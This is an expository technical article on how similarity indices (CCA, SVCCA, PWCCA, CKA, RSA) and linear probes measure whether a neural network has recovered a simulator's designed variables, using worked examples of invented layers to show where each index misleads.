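# Similarity Indices (CKA, CCA, RSA) as Evidence That a Network Recovered Known Variables

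## What is compared, and what "recovered" can mean

A similarity index is a function that takes two tables of numbers about the same examples and returns one number measuring how similar the tables are. Researchers in machine learning and neuroscience mostly use such indices to compare one neural network with another, or a network with a brain. The best known are canonical correlation analysis (CCA), centred kernel alignment (CKA) and representational similarity analysis (RSA). Some researchers also build a simulated environment around variables they choose, train a network on it, and compute an index between the network's internal activity and those variables. They take a high score as evidence that the network recovered the variables. Whether it is good evidence depends on the index and on what "recovered" means. The word covers at least four claims, and a network can satisfy some of them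 without satisfying the others.

### The experiment

The experiment starts with a simulator, a program that keeps a short list of numbers and updates them by fixed rules. For a pole hinged to a moving cart, the numbers are the cart's position, the pole's angle and how fast each is changing. The experimenter chose these numbers, called the designed variables, so their true values are known for every example. The network usually receives only observations computed from them, such as images, and learns a task such as predicting what happens next or keeping the pole upright.

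Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, trained three kinds of world model, networks that learn to predict how an environment responds to actions, on three simple simulators: a pendulum, a cart and pole, and a two-jointed arm that reaches for a target. They then froze each network, collected 1,000 fresh episodes of random movement, and tried to predict every designed variable from the network's internal code. They predicted positions well, with an error in most conditions of 0–7% of the error that the same procedure made on shuffled targets. Velocity errors were higher, at 3–22%, and higher still for networks that had learned from images. Task success was a poor indicator of these results, since two of the three kinds of model could earn high reward even when their internal forecasts went wrong within a few steps.

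To compare a network with its designed variables, the researcher runs it on n examples and records the outputs of the p units in one layer as an activation matrix X, with one row per example and one column per unit. The designed variables for the same examples form a second matrix Z, with n rows and d columns. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) defines a representational similarity measure as a function that takes two activation matrices and returns a score. A researcher can still compute the score with Z in place of one of them, but Z is an unusual input because it has few columns, each column has a name, and the experimenter sets the scale of its numbers by choosing units, such as metres or centimetres.

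Part of the motive for such experiments is the natural abstraction hypothesis, an idea from AI alignment research. It holds that the information about a system needed to predict things far away from it fits into a summary much smaller than the system, and that very different learners, including people, will arrive at roughly the same summaries. For example, temperature, pressure and volume can summarize a gas in place of an enormous list of molecular positions and speeds. If the hypothesis is right, a network's internal concepts should line up with human ones, which would make networks easier to inspect and direct. This is hard to check in the real world because nobody has a list of the correct summaries. A simulator comes with a list that somebody wrote, though it may not be the only reasonable one.

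### Variance, correlation, principal components and probes

Most of the indices assume that the columns of both matrices are centred, meaning that each column's mean has been subtracted from its entries. For each example, a centred column records how far a unit or designed variable is from its average.

The variance of a centred column is the average of its squared entries, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. Variance depends on the unit of measurement, so a set of distances has 10,000 times as much variance in centimetres as in metres. The correlation between two centred columns is the average product of their matching entries, divided by the product of their standard deviations. It ranges from −1 to 1 and does not depend on the units of measurement. Two independent variables have a correlation of zero, apart from sampling error.

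A direction in activation space is a list of p weights, one for each unit in the layer, whose squares add up to 1. Multiplying each unit's output by its weight and adding the results gives one number per example, and the variance of those numbers is the variance along that direction. The first principal component is the direction with the most variance. Each later component is the direction with the most variance among those at right angles to all the earlier ones. The variances of the p components add up to the total variance of the layer. The ranking depends only on variance, so a direction far down the list can still encode a designed variable perfectly.

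The standard tool for finding such a direction is the linear probe. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, gives the basic idea as training a classifier to predict some property from a model's representations. For a designed variable z that takes continuous values, the probe is a linear regression:

predicted z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₚxₚ + b

Here x₁ to xₚ are the outputs of the units, and the researcher picks the weights w and the constant b that minimize the squared error. The usual score is R², which equals 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of z. An R² of 1 means the probe reproduces z exactly, and an R² of 0 means it does no better than guessing the average. The researcher should compute R² on examples not used in the fitting, since a probe with very many units can fit even random labels.

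*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) gives a good reason to insist on a linear probe. A layer cannot contain more information about the designed variables than the observations that went into the network, so any such information found in the layer was already in the pixels. But a network can rearrange information into a form that is easy to use. The paper illustrates the difference with a photograph of a lion and a printout of the image file's raw bytes, where a person can act only on the photograph. Restricting the probe to weighted sums therefore makes it a test of the form the information takes in a layer.

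### Four claims under one word

The weakest of the four claims is presence, meaning that a linear probe can read a given designed variable from the layer. Presence comes in degrees. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which studies networks that control robots, distinguishes weak from strong decodability. A variable is weakly decodable if a probe works on new examples similar to those it was fitted on, and strongly decodable if the same probe still works, without refitting, after the experimenter has altered the inputs.

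Completeness means that no designed variable is missing. A code can score very well even when many are missing. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) tested the metrics commonly used to certify recovery on artificial codes built from known variables. One metric, which rewards a code when each of its units helps to predict at most one variable, gave a perfect score to a code that had lost nine out of ten variables.

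It is also not always clear what counts as missing. The same paper describes a circuit with four measurable quantities: ambient temperature, resistance, current and voltage. Resistance follows from temperature, and voltage follows from current and resistance, so only two of the four can vary freely. A layer that encodes just temperature and current has therefore lost no information. But a linear probe will predict voltage imperfectly from that layer, because voltage involves the product of temperature and current, and a linear probe can only compute a weighted sum. An experimenter whose variables constrain each other therefore has to say whether completeness means encoding every listed quantity or only those that can vary freely.

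Separation is the claim that each variable has its own unit, or at least its own direction. Joshi and colleagues describe this in terms of equivalence classes. An equivalence class is the set of transformations of the true variables that a claim of recovery treats as equally good. Under a strict claim, the network may only reorder and rescale the variables, so each unit is a multiple of one variable. Under a loose claim, any invertible linear mixture is acceptable. A linear probe has an R² of 1 in both cases, so R² alone does not show whether each variable has its own unit.

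The remaining claim, use, is that the network's output depends on the variable. Probes provide their weakest evidence for this claim. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) examines transformers, the type of network behind language models, on strings of nested brackets, where every relevant variable has an exact definition. Probes could decode nesting depth and distance even on strings unlike the training data, but deleting the directions the probes had found barely changed the networks' behaviour. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar result for networks that solve Sudoku and mazes, where deleting the probes' directions had weak effects or effects comparable to those of random controls. The concern that a network may not use what a probe can decode predates both papers. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) traces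 it to work from 2019 and to amnesic probing, a 2021 method that removes whatever a probe can find and then measures the effect on task performance.

A null result of this sort counts only against the direction that the probe found, and the network may still use the variable through another direction. According to *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026), the direction a probe finds depends on how the researcher fits it, and a variable can be decodable even if the network does not use the probe's direction. Some neuroscientists avoid this problem by calling a pattern of activity a representation only if an observer can reliably decode it and intervening on it changes behaviour in the expected way, as *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) explains.

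An index returns one number for all four claims, and that number is very weak evidence that the network uses the variable. The index is computed from X and Z, and neither contains the weights that carry the layer's activity to the output. If two networks have identical activations in some layer, but the next layer of one multiplies everything to do with z₁ by zero, every index still gives both networks the same score. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) reached a compatible result by experiment. It tested more than thirty metrics, including RSA and probe accuracy, on ten simulated systems with agreed high-level explanations and deliberately wrong alternatives. Only metrics based on intervening in the system reliably distinguished the right explanations from the wrong ones. This gives less independent support than it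 seems to, because in the controlled tests the wrong explanations either matched the right ones on all passive observations or failed only under particular interventions, which left a metric that only observes little chance of telling them apart.

### Three layers to test the indices on

Presence, completeness and separation are properties of X and Z alone, so an index could in principle track them. Three invented layers can show whether it does. The two designed variables, z₁ and z₂, are independent of each other, and a noise variable, e, is independent of both.

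| Layer | Outputs of its units | Variances of the units | Variances of z₁ and z₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | a rotation of (z₁, z₂) | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| B | z₁, z₂, e | 1, 1, 400 | 1, 1 |
| C | z₁, e | 100, 1 | 100, 1 |

Suppose the rotation in layer A is 45 degrees, so that one unit outputs (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and the other outputs (z₂ − z₁)/√2. Subtracting the second output from the first and dividing by √2 gives exactly z₁, and adding them and dividing by √2 gives z₂, so both variables are present and the set is complete. Whether they are separated depends on what separation means. Each variable has its own direction, at right angles to the other's, but neither has its own unit, because each unit has a correlation of about ±0.71 with both variables.

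Layer B meets the criteria for presence, completeness and separation, even on the strict reading, because z₁ and z₂ each have their own unit. A probe can exclude the noise by giving its unit a weight of zero. But the noise accounts for 99.5% of the layer's variance (400 of 402) and is the first principal component.

Real networks show a milder form of this imbalance. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a small network to report two independent features of a string of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was a copy of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network learned both perfectly, as measured on new examples, and read both out in the same way from its last hidden layer. Lampinen and colleagues later reported that the easy feature accounted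 for over 50% of the variance in that layer and the hard one for only about 5%. They got these figures by predicting the activations from the feature, whereas a probe predicts the feature from the activations. The two directions can give very different results. In layer B, the activations account for all the variance of z₁, but z₁ accounts for only 1/402 of the variance of the activations, or about 0.25%.

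Layer C fails on completeness because it holds z₁ and noise but not z₂, so no probe can predict z₂ better than chance. The experimenter has also left the designed variables in their raw units, in which z₁ has a variance of 100 and z₂ a variance of 1. z₁ therefore makes up 99% of the variance of both Z and the layer, although it is only one of the two variables the network was supposed to find. If the experimenter had divided each designed variable by its standard deviation, z₁ would make up half the variance of Z, with the network and the simulator unchanged.

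## Canonical correlation: CCA, SVCCA and PWCCA

Harold Hotelling published canonical correlation analysis (CCA) in 1936. Given a layer and a set of designed variables, it finds a weighted sum of the units and a weighted sum of the variables that correlate as strongly as possible, then looks for further pairs. With a single designed variable, this is the same calculation as fitting a linear probe. SVCCA (2017) and PWCCA (2018) modify CCA to compare one wide layer with another. When one side is a short list of designed variables, they can hide variables that the layer holds, or hide that a variable is missing.

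### How CCA works

Take the centred activation matrix X and the centred matrix of designed variables Z. Choose a list of weights a, one per unit, and a list of weights b, one per designed variable. Xa is then a column with one number per example, and so is Zb. CCA picks the weights that give the two columns the highest possible correlation:

ρ₁ = max corr(Xa, Zb), over all choices of a and b

This is the first canonical correlation, and the columns Xa and Zb are the first pair of canonical variables. Each later pair comes from the same search, except that the new Xa must be uncorrelated with every earlier Xa, and the new Zb with every earlier Zb. If neither matrix has redundant columns, the search ends after m pairs, where m is the smaller of p and d. The m canonical correlations all lie between 0 and 1, and each is no larger than the one before.

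Software computes all the canonical correlations together. It first whitens X and Z, replacing each matrix's columns with linear combinations of them that are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1. It then computes the matrix of correlations between the whitened columns of X and those of Z. The singular values of this matrix are the canonical correlations.

Whitening discards how much variance each direction had. A direction with a variance of 0.0001 counts as much as one with a variance of 100, so the units of measurement and the noise in layer B make no difference. For the same reason, mixing the layer's units by any invertible linear transformation leaves the canonical correlations unchanged, so CCA gives no evidence about whether the variables are separated.

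Researchers usually report one of two averages:

mean CCA = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₘ) / m

mean squared CCA = (ρ₁² + ρ₂² + … + ρₘ²) / m

The mean canonical correlation and the mean squared correlation both lose information that the full list of correlations contains. A layer with correlations of 1 and 0 has the same mean, 0.5, as a layer with correlations of 0.5 and 0.5, but the first layer encodes one combination of the variables perfectly and the second encodes every combination poorly. The mean squared correlation separates these cases (0.5 against 0.25), though reporting the full list is better still.

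### With one designed variable, CCA is a linear probe

If Z has a single column, z, then b is a single number. Multiplying z by a positive constant does not change a correlation, so b can be ignored, and CCA reduces to finding the weighted sum of units that correlates best with z.

Linear regression finds the same weighted sum as CCA. It splits z into a prediction, which is a weighted sum of the units, and an error, which is uncorrelated with every unit. Because of this, the correlation of any weighted sum of units with z equals its correlation with the prediction multiplied by the prediction's correlation with z. The first factor cannot exceed 1, so no weighted sum correlates more strongly with z than the prediction does.

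The best achievable correlation with z is the multiple correlation, R. Mean CCA is then R, and mean squared CCA is R², the usual score of a linear probe. Mean CCA makes the same fit look better than R² does. For example, if a linear probe explains a quarter of the variance of z, R² is 0.25 and mean CCA is 0.5.

Researchers usually fit CCA's weights and compute the correlation on the same examples, which amounts to scoring a probe on its training data. If the layer has as many units as there are examples, the correlation is then 1 whatever the layer encodes. Computing the correlation on held-out examples, as is good practice with any probe, avoids this.

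Like a linear probe, CCA detects only linear relationships. Suppose a pendulum swings through the full circle, spending equal time at every angle, and a layer has two units, one for the sine of the angle and one for the cosine. Together the units determine the angle exactly, but their best weighted sum has a correlation of only 0.78 with the angle in radians (R² = 0.61). If the experimenter lists the sine and cosine as the designed variables instead, the score is 1. A low CCA score can therefore mean that the experimenter and the network use different coordinates for the same quantity.

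The link with regression extends to several designed variables. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) shows that mean squared CCA equals the R² of a regression that predicts the whitened columns of the smaller matrix from the other matrix. If the layer has at least as many units as there are designed variables, and the variables are uncorrelated, mean squared CCA is the average of their separate R² values.

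When the variables are correlated, probe R² and CCA give different results. Suppose z₁ and z₂ have equal variances and a correlation of 0.9, and a layer has one unit for their sum and one for noise. A probe for either variable has an R² of 0.95, which looks like near-perfect recovery of both. The canonical correlations are 1 and 0, because whitening turns the variables into their sum and their difference, and the layer has no information about the difference. I would not call either number wrong. If the task depends on the difference, as when one variable is the position of an arm and the other is the position of its target, the mean CCA score of 0.5 is more informative. If the difference is mostly rounding error in the simulator, half of the CCA score depends on something unimportant.

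Harvey and Lipshutz (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, generalize this connection by showing that CCA and CKA both measure how well the best linear readouts from two representations agree, on average over a distribution of decoding tasks. When one of the representations is Z, its readouts are weighted sums of the designed variables. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026), a critique of similarity analysis in neuroscience, treats the link between such measures and linear readouts as established. It adds that researchers never intended CKA and its relatives to show that two systems share a mechanism.

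### Dividing by the smaller dimension

Both averages divide by m, the smaller of the two dimensions. This is harmless when a layer has hundreds of units and the experimenter has five variables, because m is then the number of variables. It is a problem when the layer has fewer dimensions than there are variables.

Suppose there are ten independent designed variables, and a layer has nine units, each a copy of a different variable. CCA gives nine canonical correlations, all equal to 1, so the score, which is their mean, is 1 even though the layer is missing a variable. Adding a tenth unit that outputs pure noise adds a canonical correlation of 0 and lowers the score to 0.9, although the layer still holds the same nine variables.

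The error can be much larger. A layer whose single unit copies one of ten designed variables also scores 1. So does a layer whose single unit outputs the sum of two designed variables, z₁ + z₂, although a probe for either one has an R² of only 0.5 when the two are independent and have equal variances. A score of 1 means only that the designed variables account for everything in the layer, whereas a claim of completeness requires the layer to account for all of the designed variables.

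The remedy is to divide by d, the number of designed variables, whatever the width of the layer. The nine-unit layer then scores 0.9 with or without the noise unit. Few networks have layers narrower than the list of designed variables, but some world models deliberately compress their observations into a short code, and SVCCA makes layers narrower before comparing them.

### SVCCA

Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, introduced the method to compare layers across networks and across stages of training. It has two steps:

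1. Find the principal components of each matrix, and keep just enough of them, starting from the largest, to explain 99% of its variance.
2. Run CCA on the components that remain, and report the mean canonical correlation.

The case for truncation is that many low-variance directions in a trained network are mostly noise, and whitening would scale them up until they counted as much as the rest. Kornblith and colleagues note that directions with very little variance also make CCA numerically unstable. Raghu and colleagues found some evidence that networks need few directions. They trained two image classifiers from different random starting points, used SVCCA to find the directions the two shared, and restricted a 512-unit layer to the top 25. The classifier was nearly as accurate as with the full layer, without retraining.

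This is evidence about the task that the classifier learned, and a designed variable may not matter much to that task. Truncation that drops the last 1% of the variance would completely remove a variable that the network stores only there. It could not have removed all of the hard feature in the experiment by Lampinen and colleagues, because that feature accounted for about 5% of the layer's variance.

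The 99% rule also has two versions. The main text of *SVCCA* refers to 99% of the variance, but the formula in its appendix adds up singular values, which are proportional to standard deviations. Small components make up a larger share of that sum than of the total variance, so the appendix's rule keeps more of them. Klabunde and colleagues define SVCCA by the share of variance, and the scores for layers A, B and C below follow that definition. The appendix's rule would give a different answer for two of those layers.

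The appendix also contains an example that can be restated for designed variables Z with 50 dimensions. One layer has 200 dimensions, of which 50 match Z perfectly and 150 are noise. In another layer of the same size, 50 dimensions match Z and the other 150 carry other useful information. CCA does not distinguish these layers, since both have 50 canonical correlations of 1 with Z. Raghu and colleagues argue that truncation does, because it shows how many directions are needed to represent each layer. The number of components kept does differ if the noise has little variance, but the similarity score is still 1 for both layers because the mean still divides by 50. A researcher who wants to know what else a layer contains therefore has to report the component count as well.

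Raghu and colleagues mostly compared layers with each other, but they also made an early comparison between layers and a target variable. They took a ResNet image classifier trained on ImageNet and examined its logits, the raw class scores that it converts to probabilities, for five classes: fire trucks, two terrier breeds and two husky-like breeds. For each class, they computed CCA between the logit and successive layers, using a Fourier transform to speed up the calculation. The CCA score for fire trucks rose much earlier in the network than the scores for the dogs, and the two breeds in each pair had almost identical curves.

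Since a logit is one number per image, these scores are in effect multiple correlations. Alain and Bengio interpret them as a measure of how easily one could predict the target from an intermediate layer. The target is the network's own estimate, which differs from the truth whenever the network makes a mistake. Google's *(SV)CCA for Representational Insights in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), the page that hosts the code, therefore overstates the target's accuracy by calling it a "ground truth output vector". A logit is also a weighted sum of the units in the last hidden layer, so that layer would score 1 even if the network classified every image wrongly. A researcher with a simulator can use a better target, the true value of the variable, which does not depend on the network.

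### PWCCA

In *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) objected instead to the plain mean, which gives every canonical correlation the same weight. They compared layers during training with the same layers at the end, and found that many of the correlations were still changing well after the network's performance had levelled off. They concluded that the corresponding directions were probably noise that the network did not need, and that an average should give them less weight.

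Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) does this with weights from one of the two matrices. If X supplies them, the calculation is:

PWCCA = (α₁ρ₁ + … + αₘρₘ) / (α₁ + … + αₘ)

αᵢ = |⟨hᵢ, x₁⟩| + |⟨hᵢ, x₂⟩| + … + |⟨hᵢ, xₚ⟩|

Here hᵢ is the i-th canonical variable on the layer's side, scaled to length 1, and xⱼ is the column of outputs from unit j. The angle brackets denote the dot product. Up to a constant, each term is a unit's standard deviation times the absolute value of its correlation with hᵢ. A canonical variable therefore gets a large weight if it correlates strongly with units whose outputs vary a lot.

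Morcos and colleagues tested the idea on pairs of artificial representations with 200 units each. Some dimensions carried a shared signal and the rest carried separate noise, and they varied the number of signal dimensions. As the share of signal fell, the plain mean of the CCA correlations fell sharply, PWCCA barely changed, and SVCCA was in between. They made the noise smaller in magnitude than the signal because they considered this typical of real networks, so the test did not cover the case where the noise is larger.

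PWCCA is asymmetric, because exchanging the two matrices changes the weights. Kornblith and colleagues handled this in their comparisons by adding the scores from both directions. In a test of recovery, a reader needs to know which matrix supplied the weights, because they reflect what is prominent in the network if they come from the layer, or in the experimenter's list if they come from Z. *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* (2025) uses PWCCA to compare the layers of speech models with a range of external properties rather than with a second network.

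Kornblith and colleagues also found a variant of PWCCA that is easier to interpret. It squares the correlations, and it squares the dot products in the weights instead of taking their absolute values. The variant equals the R² of a linear regression that predicts the matrix supplying the weights from the other matrix. Their proof assumes that the matrix supplying the weights has no more columns than the other. The result therefore holds for weights from Z when d is at most p. In that case the variant is the R² of the linear probes, averaged over the designed variables in proportion to their variances, so it depends on the units in which the experimenter records each variable.

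The theorem does not apply when the weights come from a layer wider than Z, and the two quantities can then differ greatly. In layer B, the modified score is 1 because both canonical correlations are 1 and the noise direction, which has no canonical correlation, does not contribute. Yet a regression that predicts the layer from z₁ and z₂ explains only 2/402 of its variance, about 0.5%.

With only one designed variable, none of this matters. There is one canonical correlation, its weight cancels, and PWCCA equals CCA.

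### Networks that generalise and networks that memorise

For the best-known result in their 2018 paper, Morcos and colleagues trained two groups of five identically built image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. One group learned the true labels, and the other learned labels shuffled once at random, which a network could get right only by memorising each picture. Both groups reached almost zero error on the training images. The researchers then computed PWCCA between pairs of networks, layer by layer.

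In the early layers, all the networks were about equally similar. In later layers, the generalising networks, which had learned the true labels, were much more similar to each other than the memorising networks were. Memorising networks were no more similar to each other than to generalising networks, even though all the memorising networks had learned the same shuffled labels. Ordinary distance measures did not show the difference between the groups. The unweighted mean showed the broad pattern, but not that the generalising networks became more alike again in the last two layers.

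This result made the method look promising at the time, because the method detected a difference that the researchers had created on purpose. The result is now mainly of historical interest, and Google archived the code in January 2023. It is also weak evidence about recovery, because nobody knew which variables the generalising networks had in common, or whether a person would recognise any of them.

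At the output layer, the memorising networks were nearly identical on the training images, where they all gave the same memorised answers, but not on new images. Similarly, in a simulator, an experimenter who computes CCA only on the network's training episodes could mistake memorised answers for a variable that the network can compute in general.

### Scores for layers A, B and C

The three invented layers show how much the indices can differ. All the scores are for Z in its raw units and enough examples to make sampling error negligible.

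| Layer | What it holds | Canonical correlations | Mean CCA | SVCCA | PWCCA, weights from the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | z₁ and z₂, rotated | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | z₁, z₂ and large noise | 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | z₁ and small noise, no z₂ | 1, 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.91 |

Layer A is a rotation of the designed variables, and rotation does not change CCA, so both canonical correlations are 1. Each of the layer's two principal components holds half the variance, so SVCCA keeps both and also equals 1. PWCCA is a weighted average of the two canonical correlations, so it equals 1 as well.

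In layer B, the noise alone passes the 99% variance threshold, so SVCCA keeps only the noise and discards z₁ and z₂. The noise is independent of the designed variables, so the score is 0.

The score is also very sensitive to the amount of noise. With a noise variance of 198 or more, SVCCA keeps only the noise and returns 0. Between 98 and 198, it also keeps some mixture of z₁ and z₂ to reach 99% of the variance, and returns 0.5. Below 98, it keeps all three components and returns 1. A probe has an R² of 1 at all these noise levels. Under the rule in the appendix of *SVCCA*, even the original layer B would score 1, because the standard deviations are 20, 1 and 1, and the noise makes up only 91% of their sum.

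Ridge CCA is a gentler alternative that adds a constant κ to the variance of every direction before whitening. In the version that Kornblith and colleagues analyse, a direction with variance λ contributes λ/(λ + κ) times as much to the sum of squared correlations as it would in ordinary CCA. With κ set to 1 on the layer's side only, the directions of z₁ and z₂ in layer B would count for half instead of being dropped. Kornblith and colleagues are lukewarm about the method because somebody has to choose κ and the results are no longer correlations between the canonical variables.

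Layer C is more worrying because SVCCA gives it a perfect score even though half of the variables are missing. z₁ holds 100/101, or 99.01%, of the variance in both the layer and the designed variables Z, which is just enough for SVCCA to drop the noise from the layer and z₂ from Z. SVCCA then compares z₁ with itself. If z₁ had a variance of 98, its share would be 98.99%, SVCCA would keep everything, and the score would fall to 0.5.

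Standardising the designed variables (dividing each by its standard deviation) does not solve the problem. SVCCA then keeps both z₁ and z₂ on the designed side, but still only z₁ on the other. The smaller dimension is 1 and the only canonical correlation is 1, so the score is still 1. Dividing the sum of the canonical correlations by the original number of designed variables solves the problem, giving 0.5 with or without standardising.

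PWCCA makes a smaller error on layer C. The standard deviation is 10 for z₁ and 1 for the noise, so weights from the layer are in the ratio 10 to 1, and the score is (10 × 1 + 1 × 0)/11, or about 0.91. Weights from Z give the same score, but only because z₂ has the same variance as the noise. If the experimenter standardises Z, weights from Z give 0.5, while weights from the layer still give 0.91. A reader who saw only 0.91 would probably conclude that the network had recovered both variables fairly well.

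Plain CCA gives the right answer for completeness in all three cases, and I think the reason applies more generally. Truncation and weighting are meant to stop hundreds of noise directions from lowering an average over two wide layers. When one side is a short list of designed variables, there are at most d canonical correlations to average, so the layer's extra noise directions aren't included. Truncating the layer can still reduce overfitting, because it leaves fewer weights to fit. A researcher can do this while leaving Z intact, and choose the number of components by how well they predict the designed variables on new episodes.

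## Comparing pairwise similarities: CKA and RSA

Linear probes and CCA fit weights that connect a layer's units to the designed variables. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) and representational similarity analysis (RSA) instead compare the examples with each other, without fitting weights. Suppose a cart-and-pole simulator produces two moments when the pole leans slightly left and one when it leans far right. If a layer mostly encodes the pole's angle, its activity will be similar at the two left-leaning moments and different at the right-leaning one. A researcher can tabulate the similarity of every pair of examples, once using the layer's activity and once using the designed variables, then measure how well the two tables agree.

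Both tables have n rows and n columns, whatever the number of units and variables, so they can be compared without matching units to variables. This is very convenient in neuroscience. *Representational geometry*, a review of the approach, explains that matching the neurons of a brain region to the units of a network is difficult and generally takes a separate set of experimental data. A test of recovery benefits less from skipping this step, because a probe is easy to fit when the experimenter knows every variable's true value. Skipping it also has a disadvantage, because CKA and RSA count everything in the layer that makes two examples differ, including irrelevant directions that a probe can give a weight of zero.

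### From dot products to CKA

The simplest way to measure the similarity of two examples is to take the dot product of their rows in the centred activation matrix X. It is positive if the two examples differ from the average in similar directions, and negative if they differ in opposite directions. The dot products of all pairs form the n × n matrix XXᵀ, and the designed variables give a matrix ZZᵀ of the same size. We compare the two matrices by multiplying their matching entries and summing the products. The total is large if pairs that are similar in the layer are also similar in the designed variables.

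This total can also be computed from the columns, without any pairs of examples. Take a layer with one unit, x, and a single designed variable, z. With i and j each running over all the examples, the total is:

Σᵢⱼ (xᵢxⱼ)(zᵢzⱼ) = (Σᵢ xᵢzᵢ) × (Σⱼ xⱼzⱼ) = (x·z)²

With more units and variables, the total is the sum of (x·z)² over every pair of a unit and a variable. Kornblith and colleagues based their argument for CKA on this identity, which means that comparing examples by their dot products is the same as comparing every unit with every variable.

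Because the columns are centred, each x·z is n − 1 times the covariance of the unit and the variable, so dividing the total by (n − 1)² gives the sum of the squared covariances. Each covariance is the correlation of the unit and the variable multiplied by both standard deviations. The sum is the linear version of the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which Gretton and colleagues proposed in 2005 to test whether two sets of variables are independent.

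HSIC depends on the scale of the numbers, and doubling every activation quadruples it. CKA removes this dependence by dividing by what each matrix scores against itself:

CKA = HSIC(X, Z) / √(HSIC(X, X) × HSIC(Z, Z))

Linear CKA is the cosine of the angle between XXᵀ and ZZᵀ, with each matrix written as one long list of numbers. It ranges from 0, when every unit is uncorrelated with every variable, to 1, when the two matrices are proportional. Statisticians have used it since 1976 as the RV coefficient, and Kornblith and colleagues note that it is equivalent to a coefficient Tucker published in 1951. Its value on a finite sample is biased, and Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues prove in *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) that no estimator of CKA can be unbiased.

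Writing CKA in terms of principal components shows how it differs from CCA. Let λᵢ be the variance of the layer's i-th principal component, μⱼ the variance of the j-th principal component of Z, and rᵢⱼ the correlation between the two components. Then:

CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼrᵢⱼ² / (√(Σᵢ λᵢ²) × √(Σⱼ μⱼ²))

mean squared CCA = Σᵢⱼ rᵢⱼ² / m

CCA and CKA both sum the same squared correlations between pairs of components, but CCA weights them equally, while CKA weights each one by the variances of its two components.

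The weighting makes CKA sensitive to how many units represent each variable. *Contravariance Theory* (2026), a theoretical paper on alignment between networks, points out that duplicating a feature changes its weight in CKA. Suppose two designed variables are independent and standardised. A layer with one unit for each has a CKA of 1 with Z. A layer with nine copies of z₁ and one of z₂ also holds both variables exactly, but its CKA with Z is 0.78.

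### CKA with one designed variable

If Z has a single column, it has one principal component, and the variance of that component cancels. With cᵢ as the correlation between the layer's i-th principal component and z, the formula becomes:

CKA = Σ λᵢcᵢ² / √(Σ λᵢ²)

A linear probe on the same layer has an R² of Σ cᵢ², because the principal components are uncorrelated and their contributions to R² add up. CKA uses the same squared correlations, but weights each one by its component's variance and divides the total by a quantity that doesn't depend on z.

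For a layer with one unit, λ also cancels, and CKA equals c². So CKA between two single columns of numbers is their squared correlation, which is also the R² of a probe and the square of the mean CCA score.

CKA and the probe no longer agree in wider layers. Suppose a layer has 512 directions of equal variance, one of which is an exact copy of z. The numerator is λ and the denominator is λ√512, so CKA is 1/√512, or about 0.044, even though a probe on this layer has an R² of 1. If a second layer has only one unit, whose correlation with z is 0.3, a probe explains 9% of the variance of z. CKA for that layer is 0.09, about twice the score of the layer that contains an exact copy of z. The size of a CKA score therefore does not measure the degree of recovery, and CKA can rank two layers in the wrong order.

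Trained layers rarely have equal variance in every direction, which can raise or lower the score. If z is one of the principal components, CKA is that component's λ divided by √(Σ λᵢ²). The score is close to 1 if the component dominates the layer and close to 0 if other directions dominate, as the noise does in layer B.

The numerator, Σ λᵢcᵢ², is the amount of the layer's variance that z accounts for. In the experiment by Lampinen and colleagues, the hard feature accounted for about 5% of the last hidden layer's variance and the easy one for over 50%. The denominator is at most the layer's total variance and at least the variance of its largest component, which here is more than half of the total. CKA between the hard feature and the layer must therefore lie between about 0.05 and 0.10, although the network had learned that feature perfectly.

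Comparing a CKA score with the highest score any single variable could reach in that layer helps a little. This ceiling is λ₁/√(Σ λᵢ²), the score of the first principal component. In the layer with 512 equal directions it is 0.044, so reporting it would at least show that z could not have scored higher. But if one large noise direction dominates a layer, the ceiling is near 1, and a variable encoded perfectly in a small direction would still look absent.

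The problem also affects comparisons between networks. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) considers two representations that are identical except for strong noise in one of them, spread over a great many directions. Linear CKA between them is at most about √(k/P), where k is the number of dimensions in the shared signal and P is the number of examples. With a five-dimensional signal and 1,000 examples, this bound is about 0.07.

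### The RBF kernel and its bandwidth

A kernel is a function that takes two examples and returns a measure of their similarity. The dot product is the linear kernel. CKA works with other kernels too, provided that the researcher centres the resulting n × n matrices by subtracting row and column means and adding back the overall mean. The usual alternative is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel:

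k(xᵢ, xⱼ) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

Here ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ is the distance between two examples. The similarity is 1 if the examples coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth, σ, sets how quickly it falls. Kornblith and colleagues set σ to a fraction of the median distance between examples (0.2, 0.4 or 0.8). Because σ scales with the distances, the score doesn't change when every activation doubles.

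The RBF kernel can detect nonlinear relationships. With enough data, HSIC with this kernel is zero only if the two sets of variables are independent. But dependence is a much weaker property than recovery. Suppose z takes the values −1, 0 and 1 in three examples, and a layer's only unit outputs z², giving 1, 0 and 1. The unit and z are uncorrelated, so linear CKA is 0, while RBF CKA with a very narrow bandwidth is 0.71. Yet the layer has lost the sign of z, so no probe could distinguish −1 from 1.

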